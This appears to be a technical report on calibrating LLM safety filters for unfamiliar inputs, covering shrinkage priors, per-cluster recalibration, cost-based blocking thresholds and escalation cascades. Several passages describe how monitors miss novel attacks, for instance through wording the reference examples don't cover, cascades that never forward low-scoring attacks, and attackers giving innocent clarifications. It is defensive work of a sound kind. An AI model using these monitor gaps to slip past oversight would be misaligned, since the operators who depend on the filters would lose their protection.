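An operator who has detected a far input may still need a probability that it is harmful, for instance to decide which inputs a reviewer should see first. The weighted vote can't give a sensible probability, because dividing by the total weight removes the information about how far away the anchors are. Shrinkage solves this by adding a fixed amount of imaginary evidence, which has little effect when there are close anchors and dominates the estimate when there are none.

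### Adding a prior to the weighted vote

Let y_i be 1 if anchor i is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. Let w_i be the anchor's weight, which is 1 when the anchor coincides with the input and falls towards 0 with distance. The weighted vote is

p(x) = Σ w_i y_i / Σ w_i

Now add m imaginary anchors that count fully for every input, however far away it is, and let a share π of them be unsafe. They add mπ to the numerator and m to the denominator:

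p(x) = (Σ w_i y_i + mπ) / (Σ w_i + m)

Here π is the global prior, usually the unsafe share of all the reference data pooled together, and m is the prior's weight. Suppose π is 0.05 and m is 2:

| | Near input | Far input |
|---|---|---|
| Total weight of the anchors | 8 | 0.02 |
| Weight of the unsafe anchors | 6 | 0.02 |
| Probability of harm without the prior | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Probability of harm with the prior | (6 + 0.1)/(8 + 2) = 0.61 | (0.02 + 0.1)/(0.02 + 2) = 0.059 |

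The result is a mixture of the local vote and the prior. The local vote's share is Σ w_i / (Σ w_i + m), which is 80% for the near input and 1% for the far one.

The same correction separates the two made-up inputs that both had an 88% chance of being unsafe under HoloAegis's weights. With the prior, the near input's chance falls to 41% and the far input's to 5%.

A low output can still come from either a lot of evidence or very little. An input with a total weight of 200, of which 12 is unsafe, gets 0.060, almost the same as the far input in the table, whose output is little more than the prior. The operator should therefore store the total weight next to the probability.

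The formula also assumes that the anchors are a fair sample of the traffic. Many reference sets are about half unsafe because their builders collected both classes in equal numbers. If only 5% of the traffic is unsafe, each unsafe anchor's weight should be multiplied by 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 and each safe anchor's by 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. The near input's probability then drops from 0.61 to 0.11. Taking π from such a reference set would also be a mistake, since it would give every far input a 50% chance of being harmful.

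Distant anchors can also outweigh the prior if there are enough of them. If 13,811 anchors each have a weight of 0.001, their total weight is 13.8, and a prior with m = 2 gets only 13% of the mixture. Using only the ten nearest anchors avoids this, because their total weight would be 0.01.

### The same idea in older models

Hjort's *Local Bayesian Regression* (mid-1990s) derives an estimate of the same form for continuous outcomes. The estimate combines a prior guess, with weight w₀, and a kernel-weighted local average, with weight s₀. An observation exactly at the input counts as 1, so s₀ can be read as the number of observations nearby. If the truth varies around the prior guess as the model assumes, a prior with w₀ = 2 reduces the expected squared error by 20% when there are eight equally weighted observations nearby, and by 67% when there is only one.

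Hjort estimates the prior's weight from the gap between the local average and the prior guess. The prior gets all the weight if noise alone could explain the gap, and less as the gap grows beyond that. For a safety filter, m can be thought of as describing how much the unsafe rate varies between regions of the embedding space. If those rates follow a beta distribution, the usual model for an unknown proportion, their standard deviation is √(π(1 − π)/(m + 1)). With π = 0.05, this is 13 percentage points for m = 2 and 3 points for m = 50. An operator can therefore choose m by measuring the unsafe rate in several well-covered regions. But regions without anchors have no local average to compare with the prior, so this procedure can't test the prior where the filter relies on it most.

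A Gaussian process also reverts to its prior mean far from the data, because it treats the unknown function as random, with values that are strongly correlated at nearby points and nearly independent at distant ones. *Monte Carlo Implementation of Gaussian Process Models for Bayesian Regression and Classification* applies the idea to classification by passing the function through a logistic or similar curve, which turns its value into a probability. *Classification of Computer Models with Labelled Outputs* (2020) advises choosing the prior mean with care and considering whether a classification that far from the data is useful at all.

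Setting the prior mean to the log-odds of 5% gives a prediction above 5% for inputs far from every reference example. The function's value is still uncertain there, and averaging the logistic curve over that uncertainty pulls the prediction towards one half. If the prior standard deviation is 2, the prediction is about 13%.

A Gaussian process handles many similar anchors better than the simple formula does. Suppose 100 copies of one anchor each have a weight of 0.1 for a new input. The simple formula adds these weights to get 10, which gives the copies 83% of the mixture. In Gaussian process regression, 100 copies with a correlation of 0.1 to the input together get at most 10%, because the model treats them all as information about the same distant point.

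*Posterior Network* (Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann, 2020) replaces the sum over anchors with a learned density. An encoder maps each input to a short vector, and a normalising flow learns how densely each class's training examples lie around any point. The network multiplies this density by the number of training examples in the class to get a pseudo-count, which replaces Σ w_i for that class. Each density must integrate to 1, so the number of training examples fixes the total evidence, and assigning more of it to familiar regions leaves less for everywhere else.

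By default, the network adds 1 to each class's pseudo-count. With two classes, this is exactly the shrinkage formula with m = 2 and π = 0.5, so the far input in the table would get 0.505 instead of 0.059. The mathematics works with any prior, and a later version of the method makes the choice explicit. Charpentier, Borchert and colleagues (2021), in *Natural Posterior Network*, recommend a prior that reflects the prediction one would want when the model lacks knowledge. (Some ordinary networks drift towards a constant on their own, as Kang and colleagues found, but there the training data determine the constant.)

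The evidence also provably approaches zero for almost any input that is scaled up without limit, given mild conditions on the encoder and the density. The same scaling drives an ordinary ReLU network to full confidence. The proof doesn't rule out the encoder placing an unfamiliar prompt among familiar ones, in which case the evidence is high and the prior has little effect.

In the 2020 experiments, the pseudo-counts detected unfamiliar inputs well, but much of that performance depended on training the encoder and the density together. On a dataset of electric-motor readings with two classes left out of training, the area under the precision–recall curve was 89% for the pseudo-counts and 51% for an ensemble of ordinary networks. Adding the density to an already trained encoder gave 72%, or 57% without a normalisation step between the two. A company that uses an off-the-shelf text encoder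 and fits a density to its anchors is also adding the density after the encoder has been trained.

### The unsafe rate among far inputs

The main danger of a global prior is that the pooled rate need not hold among far inputs. Suppose the shop receives 10,000 prompts, of which 500 are unsafe, and 200 of the 10,000 are far from every anchor:

| | Prompts | Unsafe | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 9,800 | 420 | 4.3% |
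| Far | 200 | 80 | 40% |
| All | 10,000 | 500 | 5% |

When the filter uses the pooled rate as its prior, it assigns each far prompt about a 5% chance of being unsafe. That implies 10 unsafe prompts among the 200, but 80 are unsafe.

A routine check might not reveal the problem. The probabilities for far prompts are too low by 35 percentage points, but far prompts make up only 2% of the traffic. If the filter is well calibrated on the rest, its average calibration error over all prompts is 0.7 points, which would look excellent, so the operator has to check far prompts separately.

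The rate among far inputs can be higher or lower than the pooled rate. Attackers have a reason to look for wording that the anchors don't cover, which would raise the rate. A new branch in Kenya would bring in a lot of harmless Swahili, which would lower it. If both happen in the same week, a single rate for all far inputs would be too low for the attacks and too high for the Swahili.

There is some evidence that unfamiliar inputs separate into groups like this. Chen, Kur and colleagues experimented with FreqMask-KM, a detector that compares a language model's internal features with clusters of safe examples, and counted how many unusual inputs were assigned to each cluster. Each language model had 50 to 200 clusters. Two to nine clusters accounted for half of the unsafe inputs, and one to three accounted for half of the harmless inputs of unfamiliar kinds. These two groups of clusters did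 not overlap on any of the six models.

The unfamiliar harmless inputs came from only two datasets, each with its own style, so real traffic would probably fall into less distinct groups. But the result suggests that the nearest anchor can be informative even when it is far away. An operator with enough reviewed inputs should estimate the rate separately for each kind of far input.

### Four choices of prior

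| Prior | Unsafe prompts it implies among the 200 | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled rate (5%) | 10 | Only the reference data, corrected for how they were sampled | Ignores that the input is far |
| Rate among reviewed far inputs (40%) | 80 | People to label a random sample | Imprecise at first, and goes out of date |
| A general guard model's verdict | Depends on the prompts | A second model, with its probabilities checked on far inputs | May fail on the same inputs |
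| A deliberately cautious value (50%) | 100 | A decision by the operator | Is not an estimate |

The most direct way to estimate the unsafe rate among far inputs is to review a random sample of them, and a small sample is enough to improve on the pooled rate. If reviewers label 50 far prompts and find 20 unsafe, the estimate is 40%, with a 95% interval of roughly 28% to 54%. That is imprecise but clearly excludes a pooled rate of 5%. The sample must include far prompts that the filter let through, because reviewers who see only blocked prompts will overestimate the rate.

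Until there are enough reviews, the operator can shrink this rate towards the pooled one with the same formula. If two of the first five prompts reviewed are unsafe, the formula gives (2 + 0.1)/(5 + 2) = 0.30.

A guard model's verdict, unlike the other three, can distinguish between far inputs. The formula stays the same, except that the guard model's probability for the input replaces π. *Residual Calibration via Local Feature-Space Refinement* (2026) studies a mixture of this kind, which gives a base prediction a weight of 1 − α and an average over the input's neighbours a weight of α. It chooses α and the number of neighbours together by minimising a criterion. The paper proves that the mixture's bias vanishes as the data grow, but the proof relies on the neighbours' weights concentrating ever closer to the input. A far input has no such neighbours, so its estimate depends entirely on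 the base prediction.

The guard model's probability may itself need correcting, because the unsafe rate in the data used to calibrate it is built into its output. *ARMD-Predict* (2026), a system that predicts antibiotic resistance, deals with the same problem when resistance is more common at one hospital than another. It works in odds, dividing out the rate in the training data and multiplying by the local one:

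new odds = model's odds × (local odds / training odds)

Suppose a guard model is calibrated on training data in which 5% of prompts are unsafe, but 40% of far prompts are unsafe. The model gives one far prompt a 0.30 probability of being unsafe, or odds of 0.43. Correcting for this difference multiplies those odds by the ratio of the far-prompt odds (0.40/0.60 = 0.67) to the training odds (0.05/0.95 = 0.053). The new odds are 5.4, a probability of 84%.

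This correction is valid only if the inputs within each class look the same in both places and only the proportions differ, which is doubtful for far inputs. The guard model that Feng and colleagues built on Gemma 2 9B caught 90.8% of familiar failures but only 31.3% of failures of types left out of its training. Suppose it flags 1% of safe prompts everywhere, and it passes a far prompt that had a 40% prior chance of being unsafe. The pass would lower that chance to 6% if the model's recall were as high as on familiar failures, but only to 32% if its recall were as low as on the left-out types. So a pass from a guard model is weak evidence that a far prompt is safe unless someone has measured the model's recall on far inputs.

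A deliberately cautious value of π can be a reasonable stopgap, but it mixes up how likely harm is with how much the operator wants to avoid it. It also affects near inputs. A near input with a total weight of 8, none of it unsafe, gets a probability of 0.01 when π is 0.05 and 0.10 when π is 0.5. It is cleaner to keep the probability as accurate as possible and express caution in the rule that turns it into an action.

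The shop would probably do best to start with the guard model's verdict, review a random sample of far prompts from the first day, and use those labels to correct the guard model. The pooled rate is a defensible starting point when nothing else is available, but it is the option most likely to make the filter underestimate the risk of new attacks.

### A separate correction for each cluster

Chen, Kur and colleagues use the same principle to fix FreqMask-KM, which had ranked unfamiliar harmless inputs as more anomalous than harmful ones on several models. They fall back on a fitted line instead of a single rate, so an input's score still affects the result when its cluster has no labels.

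Each cluster needs its own correction because the same score means different things in different clusters. On LLaMA3 8B, a single threshold was set to flag 5% of safe inputs overall. Among the 98 clusters with at least ten safe inputs, it flagged no safe inputs in 71 and more than half of them in seven others.

The procedure has three steps:

1. Fit one logistic regression to all the labelled inputs pooled together. It turns a score s into a probability σ(a₀s + b₀), where σ is the logistic function.
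2. For each cluster c, fit a slope a_c and an offset b_c to the labelled inputs in that cluster, with a penalty of λ × [(a_c − a₀)² + (b_c − b₀)²] for moving away from the pooled fit.
3. In a cluster without any labelled inputs, keep a₀ and b₀.

The penalty works like the m imaginary anchors. Its weight is fixed, while the evidence from the labels grows with their number, so a cluster with many labels gets nearly the fit that its labels alone would give. The penalty also makes a fit possible in clusters where all the labels agree, since logistic regression would otherwise push the coefficients to infinity. Standard regularisation, which shrinks the coefficients towards zero, would be a poor choice because a slope and offset of zero give every input in the cluster a probability of 50%, whatever its score.

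The labelled sample contains 1% of the unsafe inputs, 1% of the unfamiliar harmless inputs and half of the familiar safe ones. To undo this imbalance, the fit weights each input by the number of inputs it represents, which is 100 for the first two groups and 2 for the third.

With such large weights, the choice of λ matters a great deal. For example, a cluster might have only one labelled input, which is unsafe but which the pooled fit gives a 5% chance of harm. If only the offset changes, the new probability is about 90% when λ is 1, 45% when λ is 10, and 8% when λ is 100. Chen, Kur and colleagues try these three values and choose between them by cross-validation, fitting on part of the labelled sample and testing on the rest.

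A single correction for all clusters could not have improved the ranking, because a₀s + b₀ keeps inputs in the same order whenever a₀ is positive. AUROC and recall at a fixed false positive rate depend only on this order. If a harmless Swahili prompt scores 5 and an attack scores 3, doubling both scores and subtracting 7 gives 3 and −1, so the harmless prompt still ranks higher. If the two are in different clusters, the procedure can subtract 8 from the first score and 1 from the second, which gives −3 and 2 and ranks the attack higher. A cluster's slope can also become negative, which helps where unsafe inputs lie closer to the cluster's centre than safe ones do.

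The improvement was large on all six language models:

| FreqMask-KM, range over six models | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.265–0.750 | 0.962–0.986 |
| Recall when 5% of familiar safe inputs are flagged | 0%–29.5% | 68.1%–97.8% |
| Unfamiliar harmless inputs flagged at the same threshold | 12.3%–92.0% | 0.2%–4.1% |

A second detector from the same paper, which learns its own selection of features for each cluster, reached an AUROC of 0.976 to 0.990.

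Sampling one per cent of each pool required about 3,100 unsafe labels and 540 harmless ones, besides the familiar safe data, because the unsafe pool has about 314,000 inputs and the unfamiliar harmless pool has 53,877. With a far smaller sample, on the order of ten examples of each kind according to the paper, FreqMask-KM still reached an AUROC of 0.730 to 0.892. At that size, the correction can worsen the already good ranking of harmful inputs against familiar safe ones.

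The experiment was also easier than dealing with a new kind of input, because the labelled harmless inputs came from the same two datasets as the harmless test inputs, and the labelled unsafe inputs from the same collections as the unsafe ones. It therefore shows that a detector can adapt quickly to a new kind of input once someone has labelled examples of it. A third kind of harmless input might fall into clusters that the correction had just marked as dangerous. The paper reports ranking and error rates, so an operator who wants to use σ(a_c s + b_c) as a probability still has to check its accuracy.

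### Lowering confidence as inputs become stranger

A filter can also keep its verdict but lower its confidence in proportion to how unusual the input is. *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (Mao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this for a small self-driving race car. A network predicts from a camera image whether the car will still be safely on the track a given number of steps later. The paper has no experiments on text.

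The method computes two anomaly scores between 0 and 1. The perception score ρ measures how badly an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct ordinary track images, reconstructs the recent ones. The dynamics score δ measures how unusual the steering and the predicted motion are. Together they set a temperature T, which divides the log-odds of the network's prediction p:

T = T₀ × exp(w_ρ ρ + w_δ δ)

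calibrated p = σ( log-odds(p) / T )

A prediction of 0.95 stays at 0.95 if T is 1 and becomes 0.73 if T is 3. A temperature above 1 pulls every prediction towards 0.5 but never past it, so the verdict doesn't change. Both scores can't exceed 1, so T has an upper limit and this method, unlike the shrinkage formula, never completely discards the original prediction, however strange the input is.

Before applying the temperature, Mao and colleagues average the network's predictions over the original image and eight slightly altered copies. They fitted the weights w_ρ and w_δ on ordinary driving and on artificial disturbances such as fog and image compression. Then they tested the method on the physical car under four other disturbances: darkness, blur, noise in the steering and throttle commands, and processing delays.

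They measured expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between the stated confidence and the observed frequency:

| Method | Average calibration error under the four disturbances |
|---|---|
| No calibration | 0.274 |
| One fixed temperature | 0.218 |
| Temperature based on neighbour distances (the best existing method) | 0.184 |
| Averaging over altered images only | 0.162 |
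| Anomaly-based temperature only | 0.142 |
| Both, with the perception score alone | 0.116 |
| Both, with both scores | 0.116 |

The full method reduced the error by 37% compared with the best existing method, from 0.184 to 0.116. Part of that reduction came from averaging over altered images, which is unrelated to anomaly scores. The anomaly-based temperature alone reduced the error by 23%, to 0.142. Using the same two scores for shrinkage instead, also without image averaging, gave an error of 0.174. The dynamics score made no measurable difference to calibration, because a car with faulty steering soon drifts to where its camera images look unusual too.

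These figures are hard to apply to a content filter, because pulling predictions towards 0.5 suits the car unusually well. Between 43% and 71% of the frames in the four tests were safe, so a predictor that ignored the camera and always output 0.5 would have had an average calibration error of about 0.11, slightly better than the full method. If 5% of a filter's far inputs are unsafe, pulling predictions towards 0.5 would make harmless inputs look much too dangerous. The operator could instead pull the predicted log-odds towards the log-odds of the unsafe rate measured among far inputs, although Mao and colleagues did not test this.

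The constant predictor also shows that calibrated probabilities may not distinguish safe prompts from unsafe ones. If 80 of the shop's 200 far prompts are unsafe, giving every prompt a 40% chance of being unsafe is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the shop identify which 80 to stop.

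## Choosing what to do with a far input

Even if every far prompt gets the same probability of harm, the shop still has to decide how to handle each one. It can allow the prompt, block it, give a limited answer, ask the customer to clarify, or send the prompt to a stronger model or a person. The best choice depends on how likely harm is and how bad each kind of mistake would be.

### When blocking costs less than allowing

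Let p be the probability that a prompt is unsafe, c_b the cost of blocking a safe prompt, and c_m the cost of missing an unsafe one. Blocking is a mistake only if the prompt is safe, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × c_b. Allowing is a mistake only if the prompt is unsafe, so its expected cost is p × c_m. Blocking is cheaper when p × c_m is greater than (1 − p) × c_b, which rearranges to

p > c_b / (c_b + c_m)

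This is the standard threshold for decisions in which some errors are worse than others. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) uses it as the baseline that human review has to outperform.

If missing an unsafe prompt is 20 times as bad as wrongly blocking a customer, the threshold for blocking is 1/21, or 0.048. If it is 10 times as bad, the threshold is 1/11, or 0.091. The far prompt with a probability of 0.059 under the shrinkage formula is therefore blocked in the first case and allowed in the second. A prompt with a probability of 0.40, the unsafe rate among the shop's far prompts, is blocked in both.

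An operator who can't quantify the harm of a miss can work backwards from a threshold. Blocking inputs once they have a 5% chance of being harmful implies that one miss is as bad as 19 wrongly blocked customers.

When p comes almost entirely from a global prior, the rule treats all far prompts alike, so a wrong prior leads to the same mistake every time. Suppose the loss is 10 for a miss and 1 for a wrong block. A filter that gives each of the shop's 200 far prompts a probability of 0.059 allows them all, and the 80 unsafe ones produce a total loss of 800, compared with 120 if it had blocked all 200.

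### Six possible actions

| Action | What speaks for it | How its failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | No delay and no extra cost | Often not at all, until someone reports a harmful answer |
| Block | Stops new attacks without a second opinion | Complaints and lost customers, often concentrated in one group |
| Give a limited answer | Helps many honest customers and reduces the damage from a miss | Vague replies to reasonable questions, or harmful detail in a supposedly restricted reply |
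| Ask for clarification | Cheap, and gives the encoder more text to work with | Honest customers give up, and attackers invent an innocent explanation |
| Send to a stronger model | Usually fast, and can judge intent | Confident verdicts that repeat the filter's mistakes |
| Send to a person | Can settle the case and produces a label | Queues, delays and hurried decisions |

Blocking, though it looks cautious, can penalize people who have done nothing unusual except write in another language, as the harmless Swahili conversations showed. *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026), a study of text that mixes languages, examines whether a change of wording changes the action, not only the label. It uses disagreement as a simple trigger for human review. The shop could do something similar by running a Swahili prompt and its English translation through the filter, and asking a person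 to decide when the two lead to different actions.

A limited answer can reduce the harm from misjudging an input without making the misjudgment less likely. For example, the chatbot could reply to the Swahili question about bleach with an approved safety leaflet and switch off its ability to issue refunds for the rest of the conversation. These restrictions help only if they also work on unfamiliar prompts.

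A customer's reply to a follow-up question is weak evidence because attackers can lie. Suppose every honest customer and 70% of attackers give an innocent reply. That reply would lower a 0.059 probability of harm to 0.042, just below the threshold of 0.048, but it would lower a probability of 0.40 only to 0.32. A follow-up question is therefore most useful when the prompt is vague and the probability of harm is already close to the threshold.

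### What a second opinion is worth

Suppose c_b is 1, c_m is 20 and p is 0.40. Blocking has the lowest expected loss of the automatic actions, at 0.6. A review that settles the case is worthwhile if its loss is below 0.6. If a review has a loss of 0.3, it is worthwhile for every p between 0.015 and 0.70, because allowing has an expected loss below 0.3 under that range, and blocking does above it.

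Singh and colleagues also add a term for reviewers' mistakes. If a reviewer is wrong 5% of the time on both safe and unsafe prompts, the expected loss from mistakes is 0.05 × (0.40 × 20 + 0.60 × 1), or 0.43. Review is then worthwhile only if it costs less than 0.17. At an error rate of 7%, it isn't worthwhile even if it's free, because the reviewer lets through some attacks that blocking every prompt would stop.

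*READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying AI agents in companies, evaluates human review as part of the system, with its own reliability and cost. The evaluation also has to account for the customer's wait. If the customer leaves before the answer comes, the shop loses as much by reviewing a safe prompt as by blocking it. But a review also produces a label that can improve later decisions, a benefit this comparison leaves out.

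The same arithmetic applies to a stronger model. The table below compares the actions with c_b = 1 and c_m = 20. The other costs are invented: 0.3 for a review and 0.05 for a call to the stronger model, which flags 1% of safe prompts. The model's recall is either 90.8%, which Feng and colleagues found for familiar failures, or 31.3%, which they found for types left out of training.

| Action | Cost if safe | Cost if unsafe | Expected cost at p = 0.059 | Expected cost at p = 0.40 |
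|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 0 | 20 | 1.18 | 8.00 |
| Block | 1 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| Limited answer | 0.3 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.98 |
| Person who is always right | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Person who is wrong 5% of the time | 0.35 | 1.30 | 0.41 | 0.73 |
| Stronger model, 90.8% recall | 0.06 | 1.89 | 0.17 | 0.79 |
| Stronger model, 31.3% recall | 0.06 | 13.79 | 0.87 | 5.55 |

At p = 0.059, the model with high recall is the best choice by a wide margin. At p = 0.40, following the same model's verdicts is worse than blocking everything, because even after the model passes a prompt, the probability of harm is about 6%, above the blocking threshold of 4.8%. The shop should therefore block the prompt without calling the model, since a second opinion is useful only if it could change the action.

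### When escalation backfires

Large AI companies already screen traffic in stages. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on processor design that surveys current practice, Anthropic runs a simple classifier on Claude's internal activations for all traffic and sends what it flags to a stronger combination of classifiers. OpenAI's monitoring for biological misuse uses a fast topic classifier followed by a reasoning model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a Google design with two thresholds, in which a cheap classifier's score is final if it is very low or very high, and a more expensive language model classifies the cases in between. *Exstill* reports that this cascade sends about 8% of traffic to the expensive model and does better than that model alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost.

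Li and colleagues tested a similar cascade with HoloAegis as the first stage and WildGuard as the second. HoloAegis passed on any prompt with a score in a band around 0.5. The results differed sharply between benchmarks:

- On XSTest, the AUROC rose from 0.62 to 0.94. However, the band contained 96% of the prompts, and WildGuard alone had reached 0.98.
- On HarmBench, the AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.84. Among the prompts in the band, HoloAegis had an AUROC of 0.98 and WildGuard only 0.88, so escalation replaced good scores with worse ones.
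- On ToxicChat, where the two filters were equally good, the AUROC rose from 0.96 to 0.975, higher than either reached alone.

Li and colleagues conclude that operators should compare the two filters on each domain and decide once which to trust, instead of relying on the confidence of individual scores. This advice is sensible for familiar domains but harder to follow for far prompts, since a prompt that resembles no anchor may not belong to any domain the operator has tested. The operator would have to compare both filters on a labelled sample of far prompts, which could come from the reviews used to estimate the unsafe rate.

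The theory behind this result is older. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, prove that if all mistakes cost the same, the best rule is to pass an input on when

P(second model is right) − P(first model is right) > c

where c is the cost of calling the second model, in the same units as a mistake. If the first model is right on 60% of far Swahili prompts and the second on 90%, escalation is worth up to 0.30 mistakes per prompt. If the second is also right on only 60%, it is worth nothing, however uncertain the first model is.

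Confidence-based rules use only the first model's confidence. They give the best possible trade-off if the second model is about equally reliable on everything, because the first model's low confidence then always means a large potential gain from using the second. Jitkrittum and colleagues identify three situations in which this fails: the second model may be good at only some inputs, the labels may be noisy, so that no model can do well on the hardest cases, or distribution shift may make the first model's confidence misleading. All three are plausible for far prompts. They propose training a small additional model to predict the difference between the two models' chances of being right, which again requires labelled examples of such prompts.

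Sending prompts to a larger model for a second opinion can lower accuracy. Of the 1,218 prompts in *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026), the larger model was right on 37 that the smaller model got wrong, but wrong on 100 that the smaller model got right. Sending every prompt to the larger model would have lowered accuracy by about 5 percentage points. Even a perfect rule for choosing which prompts to send could have raised it by only about 3 points.

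### Low confidence and distance select different prompts

A confidence band does not detect far prompts. HoloAegis gave the two made-up inputs the same score, an 88% chance of being unsafe, although one was near the anchors and the other far away. A band that escalates scores from 30% to 70% leaves both decisions to the filter. It does escalate the prompt with a cosine of 0.90 to both banks, which is close to many anchors with conflicting labels. A distance test escalates the far input but not this one. An operator who wants to catch both kinds of doubtful prompt needs both tests.

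Low confidence is still a useful sign of error. When the guard model in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) referred the least confident half of its cases elsewhere, the error rate was 5.5% on the remaining half, compared with 17.2% on all cases, so the rate on the referred half must have been about 29%. But the guard's probabilities were well calibrated in that test, which an operator can't assume for far prompts.

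Even with shrunken probabilities, the band doesn't measure a prompt's distance from the anchors. Shrinkage gives a far prompt a probability close to the prior, such as 0.059, which is outside any reasonable band around 0.5. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) recommends centering the band on the threshold in use. For a threshold of 0.15, a margin of 0.05 escalates scores from 0.10 to 0.20, while a margin of 0.15 escalates everything from 0 to 0.30 and accounts for most of the running time. A narrow band around the shop's threshold of 0.048 would escalate the far prompt at 0.059. It would also escalate near prompts with similar probabilities, which can be distinguished from far ones only by the total weight of the anchors.

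Singh and colleagues propose a rule that seems to cover both kinds of doubt. Their classifier tests each of two labels separately and keeps those that pass. If exactly one label remains, the system acts on it. If both or neither remain, a person decides. Singh and colleagues interpret the case where neither remains as a sign that the input is atypical or out-of-distribution.

A test that keeps each label whose predicted probability meets a threshold can miss confident mistakes on far inputs. Suppose the system keeps "unsafe" if its probability is at least 0.55 and "safe" if its probability is at least 0.60. A prompt with a 0.42 probability of being unsafe has a 0.58 probability of being safe, so neither label remains and a person reviews it. If the classifier gives a far prompt a 0.88 probability of being unsafe, only "unsafe" remains, and the system blocks the prompt automatically even if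 the classifier is wrong.

A filter with two anchor banks could avoid this by keeping the label "safe" only if the prompt is as close to the safe anchors as ordinary safe prompts are, and "unsafe" only if it is as close to the unsafe anchors as known unsafe prompts are. A knitting pattern would keep neither label. Singh and colleagues did not test this version, and all 15 of their datasets contain tables of measurements, not text.

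Their main finding still applies. With a single threshold for both classes, the correct label passed the threshold for as little as 1% of rare-class examples, even when the system met its overall target. Separate thresholds raised that share by an average of 62 percentage points. Unsafe prompts are usually the rare class, so a safety filter should have a separate threshold for them.

Many cascades escalate inputs with high scores instead of uncertain ones, so a new kind of attack that gets a low score from the first stage never reaches the stronger model. *Escalate or Close* (2026) measured this with attacks on websites. A lightweight first stage ranked all requests and forwarded the top 20% to a better model, Jev, which selected which of those to send for slow, expensive examination. For one type of attack absent from training, Jev alone would have escalated 99% of cases, but the cascade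 escalated only 19% with a simple first stage based on short text sequences.

The figure rose to 97% when that first stage was replaced with a rule set that ranked requests by how anomalous they looked, without having learned from any attacks. This is good evidence for using a measure of unfamiliarity at the front of a cascade. But the rule set scored most attempts to bypass a login at zero, and the cascade escalated only 29% of them. Those requests looked like ordinary traffic, much as a harmful question about cleaning products can look like a safe one.

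Escalation also has to fit the compute budget. If the second stage examines 5% of safe traffic, it uses more compute than the first stage when each examination takes more than 20 times the compute of a first-stage call. If it examines 1%, the threshold is 100 times.

### Predicting the filter's mistakes directly

Distance is only an indirect sign that a verdict may be wrong. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) trains a second model to predict a guard model's mistakes directly. This correctness model receives a text and the guard model's verdict on it, and estimates whether the verdict is right without access to the guard model's internals. The method is meant for services whose privacy rules prevent people from reading prompts, so a far input can't be sent to a human reviewer.

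To simulate unfamiliar traffic, the researchers used 13 datasets of harmful requests, jailbreaks, hidden instructions and harmless text. They trained on 12, tested on the remaining one, and repeated this for each dataset. A model that always predicted "the verdict is right" would have the same accuracy as the guard itself, so the first column of the table is the figure to beat:

| Guard model | Guard's own accuracy | Prediction by GPT-5.4 (best variant) | Prediction by fine-tuned Phi-4 | Prediction from embeddings |
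|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 2B | 58% | 84% | 73% | 73% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68% | 79% | 76% | 71% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B | 69% | 83% | 76% | 70% |

GPT-5.4's prompt contained ten labelled examples of the task, all from the other datasets. GPT-5.4 gave the largest improvement for every guard, although it helped Qwen3Guard on only six to eight of the 13 datasets.

It is less clear that GPT-5.4 learned anything about the guards' weaknesses. With only two labels, reversing every verdict predicted to be wrong produces a filter with exactly the accuracy shown in the table. GPT-5.4 may just be better than the guards at recognising attacks. The comparison does not include a test of GPT-5.4 labelling the prompts directly, which would have separated the two explanations. If direct labelling worked as well, the correctness model would be no different from using a stronger model as the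 guard.

The correctness models that need less compute are more interesting for abstention because they produce a score for ranking verdicts. With the best models, an operator could keep the highest-ranked 24% to 36% of verdicts with an error rate of at most 10%, or 38% to 52% with at most 15%. Even at the 15% limit, which many operators would consider high, 48% to 62% of verdicts would need another decision. The researchers chose these cut-offs using the labels of the test data. An operator would have to set the cut-off before seeing any labels from the new traffic, and might get more errors.

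The scores can't serve as probabilities in the cost rule either. On the unfamiliar datasets, the average gap between predicted and observed accuracy was at least 20 percentage points for every correctness model. Faulkner and colleagues therefore recommend using the scores only to rank verdicts and sending the lowest-ranked ones to a stronger evaluator.

A distance test needs no record of past mistakes, but it misses errors on prompts near the reference examples. A correctness model can learn that a guard often fails on, say, harmless questions with alarming words, but it may be unreliable on a prompt unlike its training data. An operator could combine the two by giving the correctness model the distance as an extra input, though Faulkner and colleagues did not try this.

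### Guarantees for a filter that abstains

An operator may want a guarantee that the decisions a filter still makes by itself are reliable. In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) study how many labelled examples such a guarantee requires and how well it holds when the traffic changes.

Suppose the shop wants to certify that at least 90% of the filter's automatic decisions are correct, with at most a 5% chance of certifying a filter that isn't good enough. A filter that is wrong 10% of the time has a 4.7% chance (0.90²⁹) of getting 29 decisions in a row right, so 29 labelled decisions without a mistake are enough. But a filter with a true error rate of 5% would pass this test only 23% of the time. Giving it an 80% chance of passing takes a test that uses 179 labelled decisions and allows some mistakes.

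Separate guarantees for many groups require more labelled decisions. With 50 groups, showing that each group's error rate is below 10% takes 450 labelled decisions per group if the true rate is 5%. If the true rate is 9%, it takes 13,407 per group, because 9% is harder to distinguish from 10%.

A single guarantee for all traffic gives little assurance about far prompts, because a filter could be wrong about every far prompt the shop receives and still meet the 90% target. The shop would have to certify its decisions on far prompts separately, or send all such prompts elsewhere.

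The guarantee also applies only to traffic like the labelled sample. Priye and colleagues tested what happens when traffic differs from the sample, using CLINC, a collection of requests to a virtual assistant. Some of these requests are out of scope, meaning they match none of the assistant's tasks, so they resemble far prompts.

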